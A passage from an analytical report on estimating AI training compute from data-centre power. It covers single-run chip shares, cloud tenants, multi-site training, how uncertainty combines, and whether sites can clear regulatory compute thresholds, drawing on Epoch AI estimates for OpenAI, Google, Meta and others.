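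A developer behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since it can copy methods that others have shown to work, and so could put more of its research compute into final runs. MiniMax's share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. Final runs were still a minority of research compute at all three, which suggests that this holds for companies of very different sizes, since OpenAI's research bill was more than 20 times that of either Chinese developer.

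### From a share of spending to a share of chips

The single-run share in the formula is a share of accelerators, but nearly all the evidence above is about spending. The two can differ because companies pay different prices for similar chips. According to Anthropic's amended S-1, $5.0 billion of its compute expense in the third quarter of 2026 was for short-term commitments (reported in Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic says this compute is significantly more expensive than compute under multi-year contracts. It was 51% of the spending, but would have been only 34% of the chips if it cost twice as much per chip.

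A price difference of that size is plausible. From October 2026, Google was due to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. In a SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025, three-year rentals cost $3.30 an hour for a GB200 and $3.96 for a GB300. If Google is renting Blackwell GPUs, as Epoch AI presumes, it is paying around three times those rates. A developer that served users on expensive short-term chips and trained on cheaper long-term ones would devote a larger share of its chips to training than of its spending.

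Denain and Wu also mention a gap between a run's share of spending and its share of arithmetic. Experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs than final runs, so they get less arithmetic out of each chip. If final runs took 10% of chip time at twice the MFU of other research, they would do 18% of the arithmetic. The training compute formula already has a separate factor for MFU, so the chip share entered in it should be 10%. Using 18% would count the higher MFU twice.

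#### A year's average and a single run

Spending covers a whole year, but a final run may last only two months. Dividing by the run's length gives the share of chips it used while it was running:

> Share of chips during the run = share of the year's chip time × 365 / days

OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about 7% of its $6.8 billion cloud bill. If all of that money went to one 60-day run, and every chip cost the same, the run would have used about 43% of the year's average fleet. A 30-day run would have used 86%, and a 120-day run 21%. But the money paid for several models, so any one run probably used less. OpenAI's power capacity also tripled during the year, so the same number of chips would have been a much larger share of the fleet in January than in December.

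#### Chip counts for individual runs

Meta provides two examples that don't depend on prices. In 2024, it trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s and announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s each. If the run took place in one of those clusters, it used up to about 68% of the chips there. Meta later built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. If that run took place in the larger cluster, it used 32% of the chips.

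Epoch AI suspects that Meta never used all 100,000 chips for one complete run. The Behemoth run used under 5% of the AI chips Meta owned at the end of 2024. An outsider would have overestimated the run's chip count threefold by assuming Meta would use its whole training cluster, and more than twentyfold by assuming it would use every AI chip it owned.

### Tenants and the owner's other products

Some of the biggest owners of AI chips are companies with many uses for them besides a single training run. Google's finance chief has indicated that about half of the company's machine learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, and that just over half would in 2026. It is unclear whether these shares are of power, money or computing speed.

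The half that goes to the cloud business is not all for outside tenants, because it includes businesses' use of Google's own Gemini models. The other half is not all for Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, because Google also uses AI for products such as search, advertising and maps. Epoch AI therefore estimates DeepMind's share of each half separately. Its central values are 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

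> 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

The 90% interval for the result is 32% to 67%. In the same central estimate, about 33% of Google's compute went to outside customers and other cloud services, and about 21% to internal uses unrelated to DeepMind. Epoch AI acknowledges that the calculation involves significant guesswork.

SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind training alone takes roughly 40% of Google's compute. Training would fall in the internal half and take up 80% of it, leaving only 10% of Google's total for search, advertising, consumer chatbots and everything else outside the cloud business. Either the SemiAnalysis estimate is too high, or the two companies are counting different things.

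Meta also needs many chips for the AI systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI lab, had between 33% and 80% of Meta's running chips at the end of 2025, with a central value just over 50%. The main evidence is a set of analysts' estimates, including some offhand remarks on a podcast. Meta also announced in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", which excludes generative AI. Generative AI could still have received most of the AI spending, because capital spending covers more than AI. For example, if 70% of capital spending was for AI, and the core business received 51% of the total, including everything not spent on AI, then 21% of the total went to AI for the core business and 49% to generative AI, which is 70% of the AI spending.

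These ranges cover everything the labs do, including running their finished models for the public, so the share available for a single training run is smaller. The ranges are also averages over many sites. Google could give one building entirely to cloud customers and the next entirely to DeepMind, and multiplying either building's chips by 46% would then give the wrong number, even if 46% is right for the company.

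#### Colossus 1

The company using a site can change while the chips and building stay the same. xAI built Colossus 1, and Epoch AI assumes that it used the whole site until May 2026. SpaceX, xAI's new owner, then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Estimates of the computing available for a training run should therefore count Colossus 1 toward xAI before the handover and toward Anthropic afterward.

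Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's S-1. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee while the capacity ramped up in May and June. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 when it filed the S-1, so the site had both its owner's training run and a tenant.

Forlini reports that Anthropic's deals with SpaceX between May and October gave it access to up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. The first deal, at $1.25 billion a month, would come to only $45 billion over three years, so the later deals must be larger. SpaceX has also signed up Google and Reflection. If Google's 110,000 GPUs are at Colossus 2, they take up about a quarter of the site's computing capacity, leaving SpaceX at most three-quarters for a training run of its own.

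AI developers can also train models at sites they don't own. xAI trained Grok 2, an earlier model, on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, so the owner named on a permit is often the developer's landlord.

### How much a developer could move to training

A developer that normally gives a fifth of its chips to its largest run could give more. Moving chips from experiments costs the least, because it loses no immediate revenue. A developer with half its chips on research and half serving users could, in principle, put all its research chips into one run. Adding half of the chips that serve users would give the run 75% of the fleet. The developer's other research would stop for the length of the run, which would delay later models.

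Moving chips from serving users to training is expensive. Anthropic's revenue averaged $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If the company moved half its inference chips to a 60-day training run and revenue fell in proportion, it would lose about $5.5 billion. That is 11 times the estimated cost of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024. Customers might also switch to a competitor and stay there.

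Anthropic's spending suggests that it preferred to rent more chips, even at high prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company expects to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity later. A developer with enough money can rent chips for a training run without disrupting service to its users, if chips are available.

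Contracts limit how many chips Anthropic can move to a training run. It had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn at the end of September, according to Sacra, so it can't just stop serving those customers. When a cloud company runs a developer's model for the cloud company's own customers, the developer may have no control over the chips. Suppliers can also take chips back. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that cloud suppliers might put their own needs first, and SpaceX has to give only 90 days' notice, which is 1.5 times as long as a typical run.

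If an inference site has fewer switches between racks, its chips would spend more time waiting for one another in pre-training, which would lower MFU. They would be better suited to generating answers for reinforcement learning, which requires much less communication between groups of chips. At Reflection, about four-fifths of the GPUs in the reinforcement learning stage generated answers, so converted inference chips could contribute a lot to that stage even if they were nearly useless for pre-training.

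Chips of different kinds are harder to combine. A pre-training run normally uses one kind of chip, because faster chips would have to wait for slower ones at every step. Anthropic has software that divides its work among Trainium chips, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, so it can move user traffic from one kind of chip to another and free a large group of the same kind for training.

A developer with enough chips for its busiest hours has spare ones at night, which it can use for experiments or generating data. A pre-training run benefits less, because adding and removing chips every few hours would interrupt it.

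#### A range for the formula

For a site that hosts a large training run, the following values seem reasonable. They are judgments, based mostly on Meta's two runs.

| Single-run share | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | Lower than the Behemoth run, to allow for tenants and inference |
| Central | 50% | Midway between Llama 3 (68%) and Behemoth (32%) |
| High | 90% | One developer uses the whole site but keeps some chips spare |

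The high value is also a reasonable upper limit on the share a developer could use for one run if it controls the site and the network suits training. Beam's main run, for example, used 89% of the GPUs in each rack. If other companies rent part of the site, the limit is 90% of the remaining chips. A site that only serves users has a share of zero, so the table can't be used to determine whether a site is hosting a training run.

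With the central MFU and goodput, a 90-day run would use 1.0e27 FLOP on half of the 1 GW site's chips and 1.8e27 FLOP on 90% of them. The difference comes entirely from how the developer chooses to use chips it already has.

### Training across several sites

One run can also use more chips than any single site holds. In the simplest method, each site has a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text. After each step, the sites exchange their calculated adjustments and apply the average to every copy, so the copies stay identical, as they would in one building.

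The amount of data that sites must exchange depends on the size of the model. For DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters at two bytes each, every site would have to send about 1.3 terabytes per step. To finish the exchange in two seconds, about a tenth of the model's 19.9-second step, two sites would need a connection of about 5.4 terabits per second in each direction. Large technology companies can build fibre links that fast. Distance matters less, since a signal takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre.

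Frontier developers already train single models across multiple data centers. Google disclosed in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, on TPUs working in step across multiple data centers. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its staff said they had pre-trained the model across several data centers at once. The 9.6% estimate for OpenAI includes GPT-4.5, so at least one of the final runs it covers was larger than the portion run at any one site. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network so that they could train a model together.

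Other methods work over much slower connections. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In a test with eight groups, this cut communication by a factor of 500 with little or no loss in quality. The same reduction would lower the bandwidth needed in the DeepSeek-V3 example to about 11 gigabits per second.

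In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The run took about 6e22 FLOP, roughly one six-hundredth of the compute for Llama 3 405B. This shows that the method works over ordinary long-distance connections, but a frontier run might lose more speed or quality.

To estimate the compute for a run across several sites, an analyst can apply the training compute formula to each site and add the results. If a developer used half the chips at each of three 1 GW sites for 90 days, with no loss from communication, the run would use 3.0e27 FLOP, 1.5 times as much as a run on all the chips at one site. If exchanging data added two seconds to every 20-second step, the total would fall to about 2.7e27 FLOP.

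## How wide is the combined uncertainty?

An outsider who knows roughly how much power a 1 GW site has, and which generation of chips it holds, can estimate its computing capacity to within a factor of about 1.7. The compute that the site could supply for a 90-day training run is uncertain by a factor of about 2.3, and the compute that a run there actually used is uncertain by a factor of nearly 4. These factors describe 90% intervals, so a factor of 1.7 means the true value has a 90% chance of lying between the estimate divided by 1.7 and the estimate multiplied by 1.7.

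### How errors combine in a product

The two conversion formulas only multiply and divide, so an input that is 20% too high makes the result about 20% too high or 17% too low. Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions. On the natural log scale, an estimate that is twice the true value has an error of +0.69, and one that is half the true value has an error of −0.69.

The variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. NIST's *Combining uncertainty components*, a reference page from the US standards agency, gives the rule for products, which is to add the squares of the percentage errors. This works well for small errors, but percentages are awkward for large ones because a factor of two is 100% upward and only 50% downward. JCGM (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, notes that taking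 logarithms turns a product into an exact sum.

If every input has a 90% range, the calculation is short:

> Spread of one input = ½ × ln(high / low)
>
> Combined spread = √(spread₁² + spread₂² + spread₃² + …)
>
> Factor either way = e^(combined spread)

For example, two inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5 have spreads of 0.41 each and a combined spread of 0.57, which is a factor of 1.77. The combined error would reach the product of the two factors, 2.25, only if both inputs were off by the full amount in the same direction, which rarely happens if their errors are independent.

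Ranges with other probabilities have to be converted to 90% ranges before they are combined. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a spread of 0.336 (the natural log of 1.4). In a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle and a 90% range extends 1.64, so the 90% spread is 0.336 × 1.64 / 1.28, or 0.43, which is a factor of 1.54.

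### Errors that inputs or sites share

The formula fails when one error affects several inputs. JCGM illustrates this with ten 1,000-ohm resistors that a laboratory calibrates against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. If the ten errors were independent, the combined uncertainty of the resistors in series would be 0.32 ohms. But an error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction, so the true uncertainty is 1 ohm.

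The same problem arises when an analyst adds up the power of ten similar data centers. If each site's estimate had an independent error of a factor of 1.54, the total would be uncertain by a factor of only about 1.15. If the whole error came from the same cooling model, the total would be as uncertain as the estimate for a single site. The real uncertainty is probably in between, because some errors, such as a wrong cooling overhead, affect every site, and others, such as a miscounted fan, affect only one.

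Shared errors can also cancel out. For example, if the GB200's rack power figure is wrong, the resulting errors in its server and IT overheads cancel. Treating those two errors as independent would overstate the uncertainty in the number of chips per megawatt of IT power.

### Ranges for the 1 GW site

The next table gives a 90% range for each input. "Sourced" means Epoch AI published the range or the error it is based on, and "illustrative" means the range is a judgment. The middle of each range is the geometric mean of the low and high values, which is halfway between them on a log scale.

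| Input | 90% range | Middle | Factor either way | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 0.65 to 1.54 GW | 1 GW | 1.54 | Sourced, but for IT power |
| Peak PUE | 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.24 | 1.13 | Illustrative |
| IT overhead | 1.00 to 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.16 | Sourced |
| Chip mix (computing per watt) | 17% below to 20% above the GB200 | GB200 | 1.20 | Illustrative |
| MFU, share of 8-bit peak | 8% to 30% | 15.5% | 1.94 | Illustrative |
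| Goodput | 70% to 95% | 82% | 1.16 | Illustrative |
| Run length | 30 to 120 days | 60 days | 2.00 | Illustrative |
| Single-run share | 20% to 90% | 42% | 2.12 | Illustrative |

Some of the middle values differ from the central values in earlier sections. For example, the middle MFU is 15.5% instead of 18%, because the low end of the range, 8%, is further from 18% on the log scale than the high end, 30%. The middle peak PUE is 1.24, lower than the 1.4 in the original example, which raises the accelerator count from 341,000 to about 378,000.

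The range for facility power is a compromise, because Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 applies to its estimates of IT power and nobody has published a similar figure for facility power. An analyst who estimates IT power directly from cooling equipment can leave out the peak PUE, but this only reduces the factor for computing capacity from 1.66 to 1.64.

Some uncertainty may also be counted twice, which JCGM warns against. Epoch AI checked some of its power estimates against values calculated from chip counts. Those values depend on the IT overhead, so the factor of 1.4 may already include part of the overhead's uncertainty. Leaving out both the peak PUE and the IT overhead would give a combined factor of 1.60.

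### Capacity, potential and actual compute

Each row of the following table adds inputs to the row above it. "Potential compute" is what a 90-day run on 90% of the site's chips would use. The run's length and share of the chips are fixed because the owner can choose them. "Actual compute" is what the site's largest run used, so those two inputs are uncertain.

| Quantity | Uncertain inputs | Middle | 90% interval | Factor either way |
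|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Facility power, peak PUE, IT overhead, chip mix | 955,000 H100e | 575,000 to 1.6 million | 1.7 |
| Potential compute | The same, plus MFU and goodput | 1.7e27 FLOP | 7.2e26 to 3.9e27 | 2.3 |
| Actual compute | The same, plus run length and single-run share | 5.3e26 FLOP | 1.4e26 to 2.0e27 | 3.8 |

Multiplying all eight factors would give 23, six times the combined factor of 3.8. An analyst who sets every input to its lowest or highest value therefore gets a range far wider than the 90% range.

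The interval for actual compute applies only if the site hosted a large training run. Even then, the top of the interval is slightly too high, because the smooth curve for the single-run share puts about a 3% probability on values above 100%, which are impossible.

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels estimates for individual models "Confident" if they are accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within 30. Those estimates usually start from the model's parameters and training data, or from known hardware and training time. If the inputs above are right, an estimate of actual compute based on a site's power would fall just outside the "Confident" range.

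#### Which inputs matter most

The formula squares each spread, so the widest ranges account for most of the combined variance. The next table shows each input's share.

| Input | Computing capacity | Potential compute | Actual compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run share | – | – | 32% |
| Run length | – | – | 27% |
| MFU | – | 61% | 25% |
| Facility power | 73% | 26% | 11% |
| Chip mix | 13% | 5% | 2% |
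| Goodput | – | 3% | 1% |
| IT overhead | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Peak PUE | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Better values for the overheads would hardly reduce the uncertainty. Even with the exact peak PUE of the 1 GW site, the estimate of actual compute would still be uncertain by a factor of 3.8. Knowing the exact facility power would help more with computing capacity, reducing its uncertainty from a factor of 1.7 to 1.3.

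The ranking depends on the illustrative ranges. An analyst could instead use an MFU of 20% to 45% of the 16-bit peak, a run length of 60 to 180 days and a single-run share of 10% to 80%, with no separate allowance for lost time. The 10% share is close to the portion of OpenAI's 2024 research compute spending that Epoch AI attributes to final training runs, although that portion is an average over a year.

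With these ranges, actual compute is again uncertain by a factor of 3.8, and its middle value rises from 5.3e26 to 7.2e26 FLOP. If the analyst fixes the single-run share but leaves the run length uncertain, the factor falls to 2.3. The single-run share now accounts for 60% of the variance in actual compute, and MFU for only 9%. The single-run share contributes the most variance with either set of ranges, but the ranking of the other inputs is less certain.

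JCGM accepts ranges based on judgment and says they can be as reliable as statistics from a few measurements. Even with ten independent measurements, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain by 24%. There are fewer than ten public MFU figures for whole frontier-scale runs, so a more precise calculation from the same evidence would not make the result much more trustworthy.

#### What if the inputs depend on each other?

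A new cluster with inexperienced staff may have both low MFU and low goodput. If the two always rose and fell together, the uncertainty factor for potential compute would be 2.6 instead of 2.3.

Run length and single-run share probably move in opposite directions, because a developer aiming for a given amount of training can use half the chips for twice as long. If their logarithms had a correlation of −0.5, the factor for actual compute would fall from 3.8 to 3.0. Too few runs are public to measure this correlation, so the calculation above treats the two as independent.

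### When the chip type is unknown

The chip mix range assumes the analyst knows that the site's chips are roughly as efficient as the GB200. Otherwise, the range must be wider. A reasonable low end is about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, based on Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's Horinger campus. The GB200's 1,210 is a reasonable high end for a site already running.

| Knowledge of the chips | H100e per MW of IT power | Middle capacity of the 1 GW site | 90% interval | Factor either way |
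|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly as efficient as a GB200 | About 1,010 to 1,450 | 955,000 H100e | 575,000 to 1.6 million | 1.7 |
| Unknown | 480 to 1,210 | 600,000 H100e | 310,000 to 1.2 million | 1.9 |

The middle value changes more than the width. It falls by more than a third because most other chips do less arithmetic per megawatt than the GB200. A smooth range is a crude way to describe a choice between a few kinds of chips. For example, if the site has either H100s or GB200s, its true capacity is near one of two values, and an estimate halfway between them would be wrong in either case.

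Not knowing the chip type raises the uncertainty in actual compute only from a factor of 3.8 to 4.0, because uncertainty about the training run itself is much larger than uncertainty about the chip.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

The calculation for computing capacity can be compared with a more detailed one for a whole company. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, disclosed in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company had 0.2 GW of compute in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. The article doesn't specify which kind of power these figures measure.

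Epoch AI converts the 1.9 GW into H100-equivalents with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the median of these results as the central estimate and the 5th to 95th percentiles as the interval. This method can handle lopsided ranges that the log formula can't.

| Step | Middle | 90% range |
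|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | 1,900 MW | Fixed |
| Rounding error | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Adjustment for the kind of power | 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Adjustment for errors in OpenAI's figure | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| **IT power** | **1,950 MW** | **1,441 to 2,291 MW** |
| Delay between sale and use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| IT overhead | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| **Computing capacity** | **1.74 million H100e** | **1.25 to 2.19 million** |

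#### From disclosed power to IT power

OpenAI seems to have rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so each could be off by up to 50 MW. That is under 3% of the 2025 figure but 25% of the 2023 one. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's chart and found that their heights match the rounded labels, so the chart doesn't provide more precise values.

Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10% chance that it meant facility power. In the facility case, the simulation divides the power by a PUE between 1.1 and 1.7. The lowest 5% of results are roughly the half of the facility cases with the higher PUEs, so the cutoff falls near the geometric mean of the PUE range, 1.37. Dividing 1 by 1.37 gives the 0.73 in the table.

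The facility case also makes the final interval lopsided, with the lower end a factor of 1.39 below the central estimate and the upper end a factor of 1.26 above it. The facility case hardly affects the upper end, where the log formula gives a factor of about 1.29, close to the simulated 1.26.

Epoch AI prefers IT power because the tech industry quotes it more often and because facility power would imply a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because dividing 1.74 million H100e by the middle PUE of 1.37 gives about 1.27 million. A total near 1 million requires a PUE close to 1.7, which would be high for large, modern data centers.

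#### From IT power to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI assumes OpenAI's new chips each year match Nvidia's sales mix, because OpenAI mainly rented Nvidia chips through 2025. It also assumes the chips stay in OpenAI's fleet for several years, since cloud contracts are usually long.

The simulation divides new power among chip types in proportion to the total power each type needs. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million A100s that need 1,000 watts each. If OpenAI adds 100 MW, 60 MW goes to H100s and 40 MW to A100s, enough to run 40,000 of each.

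The delay between a chip's sale and its use affects this mix. Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation around the end of 2024, so a longer delay would mean that more of OpenAI's 2025 additions were H100s and H200s, which do less arithmetic per watt. According to Epoch AI, the fleet's computing per megawatt could be 17% lower or 16% higher than the central estimate because the delay is uncertain. The illustrative range for the chip mix at the 1 GW site is about the same size.

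#### The check against cloud spending

Epoch AI's second estimate for OpenAI is based on cloud spending instead of power. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending rate at the end of each year, then divided it by the price of renting GPUs. This gives an estimate of 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

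The steps are easy to approximate. If spending grew steadily by a factor of 2.4 a year, it reached an annual rate of about $24 billion by the end of 2025. Spending that much to rent 1.64 million H100e for a year works out to about $1.70 per H100e-hour. At $1.30, the hourly price of a three-year H100 rental in SemiAnalysis' August 2025 survey, the same money would rent about 2.1 million. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the prices OpenAI had agreed to.

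The central estimates from power and spending differ by only 6%, and they share few inputs, since the spending estimate doesn't use server power or IT overhead. Their agreement is good evidence that the power estimate isn't wrong by a factor of two. But it doesn't show which kind of power OpenAI meant, because the estimate of 1.27 million H100e for facility power is also within the spending interval.

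The estimates were further apart a year earlier, when the spending estimate was 32% higher than the power estimate. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate for both years because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity, whereas converting a year's spending into a rate for December requires assuming how spending grew during the year.

Both methods probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models, so their agreement can't reveal that omission. Adding 25% for these chips would give 2.2 million H100e, at the very top of the published interval. Adding 50%, which Epoch AI considers the upper bound, would give 2.6 million, well above the interval. The interval leaves out this uncertainty because whether to count the chips is a question of definition.

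A looser check comes from Nvidia's annual report, where the company wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue through cloud purchases. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI. Its estimate of 1.74 million H100e is about 13% of the more than 13 million that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. But Nvidia gave no percentage, so half or twice that share might also have counted as meaningful.

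### Why the interval for OpenAI is narrower

OpenAI's interval corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 either way, compared with 1.66 for the 1 GW site. Most of the difference comes from the power figure. An outsider has to estimate the site's power from its equipment, with an error of up to a factor of 1.54. OpenAI presumably knows its own power, and Epoch AI allows for an error of only about 10% to 20% in the company's figure. Using that smaller error for the 1 GW site would lower its factor to 1.35.

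Peak PUE accounts for some of the remaining gap, because it affects every estimate that starts from facility power but only a tenth of the simulations for OpenAI.

OpenAI's chip mix is also easier to guess than a single building's, because its chips are spread over many sites and their mix probably resembles Nvidia's average sales over several years. Applying OpenAI's narrow interval to one of the data centers it rents would therefore understate the uncertainty.

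### Which extra fact helps most

The table shows how the factors for the 1 GW site change if the analyst learns one more fact. In the chip count row, the analyst still knows only roughly how fast each chip is. In the tenant row, the tenant turns out to be a developer that trains there, which narrows the single-run share to between 60% and 90%.

| Extra fact | Computing capacity | Potential compute | Actual compute |
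|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Exact chip type | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Chip count | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Tenant | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The chip count helps most with computing capacity and potential compute because it replaces the facility power, the peak PUE and the IT overhead. Epoch AI likewise considers power estimates based on chip counts more trustworthy than those based on cooling, though the counts are harder to find. Even with a known chip count, potential compute is uncertain by a factor of 2.0 because the MFU is still uncertain. Knowing the exact MFU instead of the chip count would leave a factor of 1.7.

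If the analyst has no idea what kind of chips the site holds, the chip type becomes more useful than the count. Learning the type would lower the factor for computing capacity from 1.9 to 1.6. Learning only the count would leave it at about 2.0, because each chip could be anything from a Trainium2 at 0.66 H100e to a GB200 at 2.53. Dividing the site's power by the count could help identify the chip, but a GB200 needs only 1.44 times as much IT power as an H100, and a power estimate can easily be wrong by that much.

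The tenant is the most useful of the three facts for estimating actual compute, but it is often secret. For example, Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the chips at Google's Omaha site, but labels it "speculative" that Google DeepMind uses them. Even knowing the tenant may not be enough, because the 60% to 90% range applies only if the tenant uses the site mainly for training.

Knowing the number of chips used in the run would help even more. Because Meta disclosed that it used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, an outsider can estimate that run's compute without knowing which cluster it used or how much power the cluster had. A known chip count and a rough idea of each chip's speed lower the uncertainty factor for actual compute to 2.7. Learning the run's length as well lowers it to 2.0, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from MFU.

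## Can the estimate show which developer could train a frontier model?

A gigawatt campus full of recent Nvidia GPUs could almost certainly train a model above the compute thresholds in current law. It is much harder to say whether it could match the largest current training run, and power figures often aren't enough to tell which of two leading developers could train the larger model.

### Megawatts needed for a given run

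The two conversion formulas also work in reverse. An analyst who starts from the total arithmetic of a training run can calculate the facility power it needs:

> Facility power = training compute × peak PUE × TDP × server overhead × IT overhead / (peak FLOP/s × MFU × goodput × single-run share × seconds)

With the optimistic inputs of the first 1 GW example, a 90-day run of 1e26 FLOP needs about 7,350 GB200 GPUs and 22 MW. With the middle values from the error calculation and 90% of the chips assigned to the run, the same run needs about 22,600 GPUs and 60 MW.

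| Training run | Power with the first example's inputs | Power with the middle values | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 2.2 MW | 6 MW | 2.6 to 14 MW |
| 1e26 FLOP (California threshold) | 22 MW | 60 MW | 26 to 140 MW |
| 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 108 MW | 300 MW | 130 to 700 MW |
| 4e27 FLOP (recent trend) | 860 MW | 2.4 GW | 1.0 to 5.6 GW |

The intervals use the factor of 2.3 for potential compute, which includes the error in an outsider's estimate of the site's power. If the outsider knows the site's power exactly, the factor falls to 2.1, and a run of 1e26 FLOP would need 29 to 124 MW.

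The last row extrapolates from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, but it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. Seventeen months of growth at that rate would bring the largest runs to between 3.6e27 and 4.9e27 FLOP by December 2026.

### Clearing a fixed threshold

The same error calculation gives the chance that a site could complete a run of a given size in 90 days. The next table assumes Blackwell GPUs and errors that follow a bell curve on the log scale.

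| Estimated facility power | 1e25 FLOP | 1e26 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP | 4e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 84% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 30 MW | Over 99% | 9% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 60 MW | Over 99% | 50% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 100 MW | Over 99% | 84% | 2% | Under 1% |
| 300 MW | Over 99% | Over 99% | 50% | Under 1% |
| 1,000 MW | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% | 4% |

For a gigawatt campus, even the bottom of the 90% interval, 7.2e26 FLOP, is about seven times the California threshold. No plausible error in PUE or MFU would bring the estimate below that threshold.

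When an estimate is close to a legal threshold, a change in any input can move it to the other side. Google's site in Red Oak, Texas, had about 47,000 H100e in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. At the middle values, 90% of those chips could do 8.2e25 FLOP in 90 days, just under the California threshold. A 120-day run would reach 1.1e26, just over it. Even if the chip count is exactly right, uncertainty about MFU and goodput leaves a 90% interval of 4.2e25 to 1.6e26 for the 90-day run.

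Neither legal threshold has a time limit, so a small site can pass it by training for longer. A 20 MW site would need about 270 days to reach 1e26 FLOP. California's total also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which a developer might do months later in another building. A site that falls short in 90 days could therefore still produce a model that the law covers.

Clearing the threshold has also become common. A 90-day run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 57,000 H100e at the middle values, and more than 30 sites in Epoch AI's data had at least that many by mid-2026. The threshold separates these sites from ordinary data centers but doesn't identify the few developers at the frontier.

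### Matching the largest current run

A regulator might instead ask whether a site could match the largest training run so far. The 1 GW site could do about 1.7e27 FLOP in 90 days, more than three times the compute used to train Grok 4. But if the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, they passed 1.7e27 FLOP nine or ten months after Grok 4, in spring 2026, and the answer changed from yes to no without any change to the site.

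At that growth rate, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals six or seven months of growth. An outsider who gets everything right except the MFU can easily be half a year off in judging when a site will no longer match the leaders. The size of the largest run is also uncertain. If its 90% range is a factor of 3 either way, the ratio of the site's potential compute to that run's compute is uncertain by a factor of about 4.

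Computing capacity at individual sites has been growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs. Epoch AI finds that the record for capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, or 3.3x a year. Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100e, could do about 1.9e27 FLOP in 90 days if one developer used 90% of it, about half the 4e27 FLOP on the trend line for training runs.

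So either the largest runs have fallen behind the old trend, or their developers are using several sites, training for longer, or getting more compute out of each chip than the middle values imply. We can't tell which from power figures. But no single site in Epoch AI's data had enough chips by mid-2026 to make a 90-day run of 4e27 FLOP likely, which suggests that whether a developer could train a frontier model increasingly depends on its whole fleet.

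### Ranking the leading developers

Epoch AI has estimated the fleets of five developers at the end of 2025, meaning all the chips each one used for research, training and serving users. The medians and intervals below come from its announcement of the estimates, and the evidence comes from its documentation. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI.

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e | Factor either way | Main evidence |
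|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 1.3 | Its own power figures |
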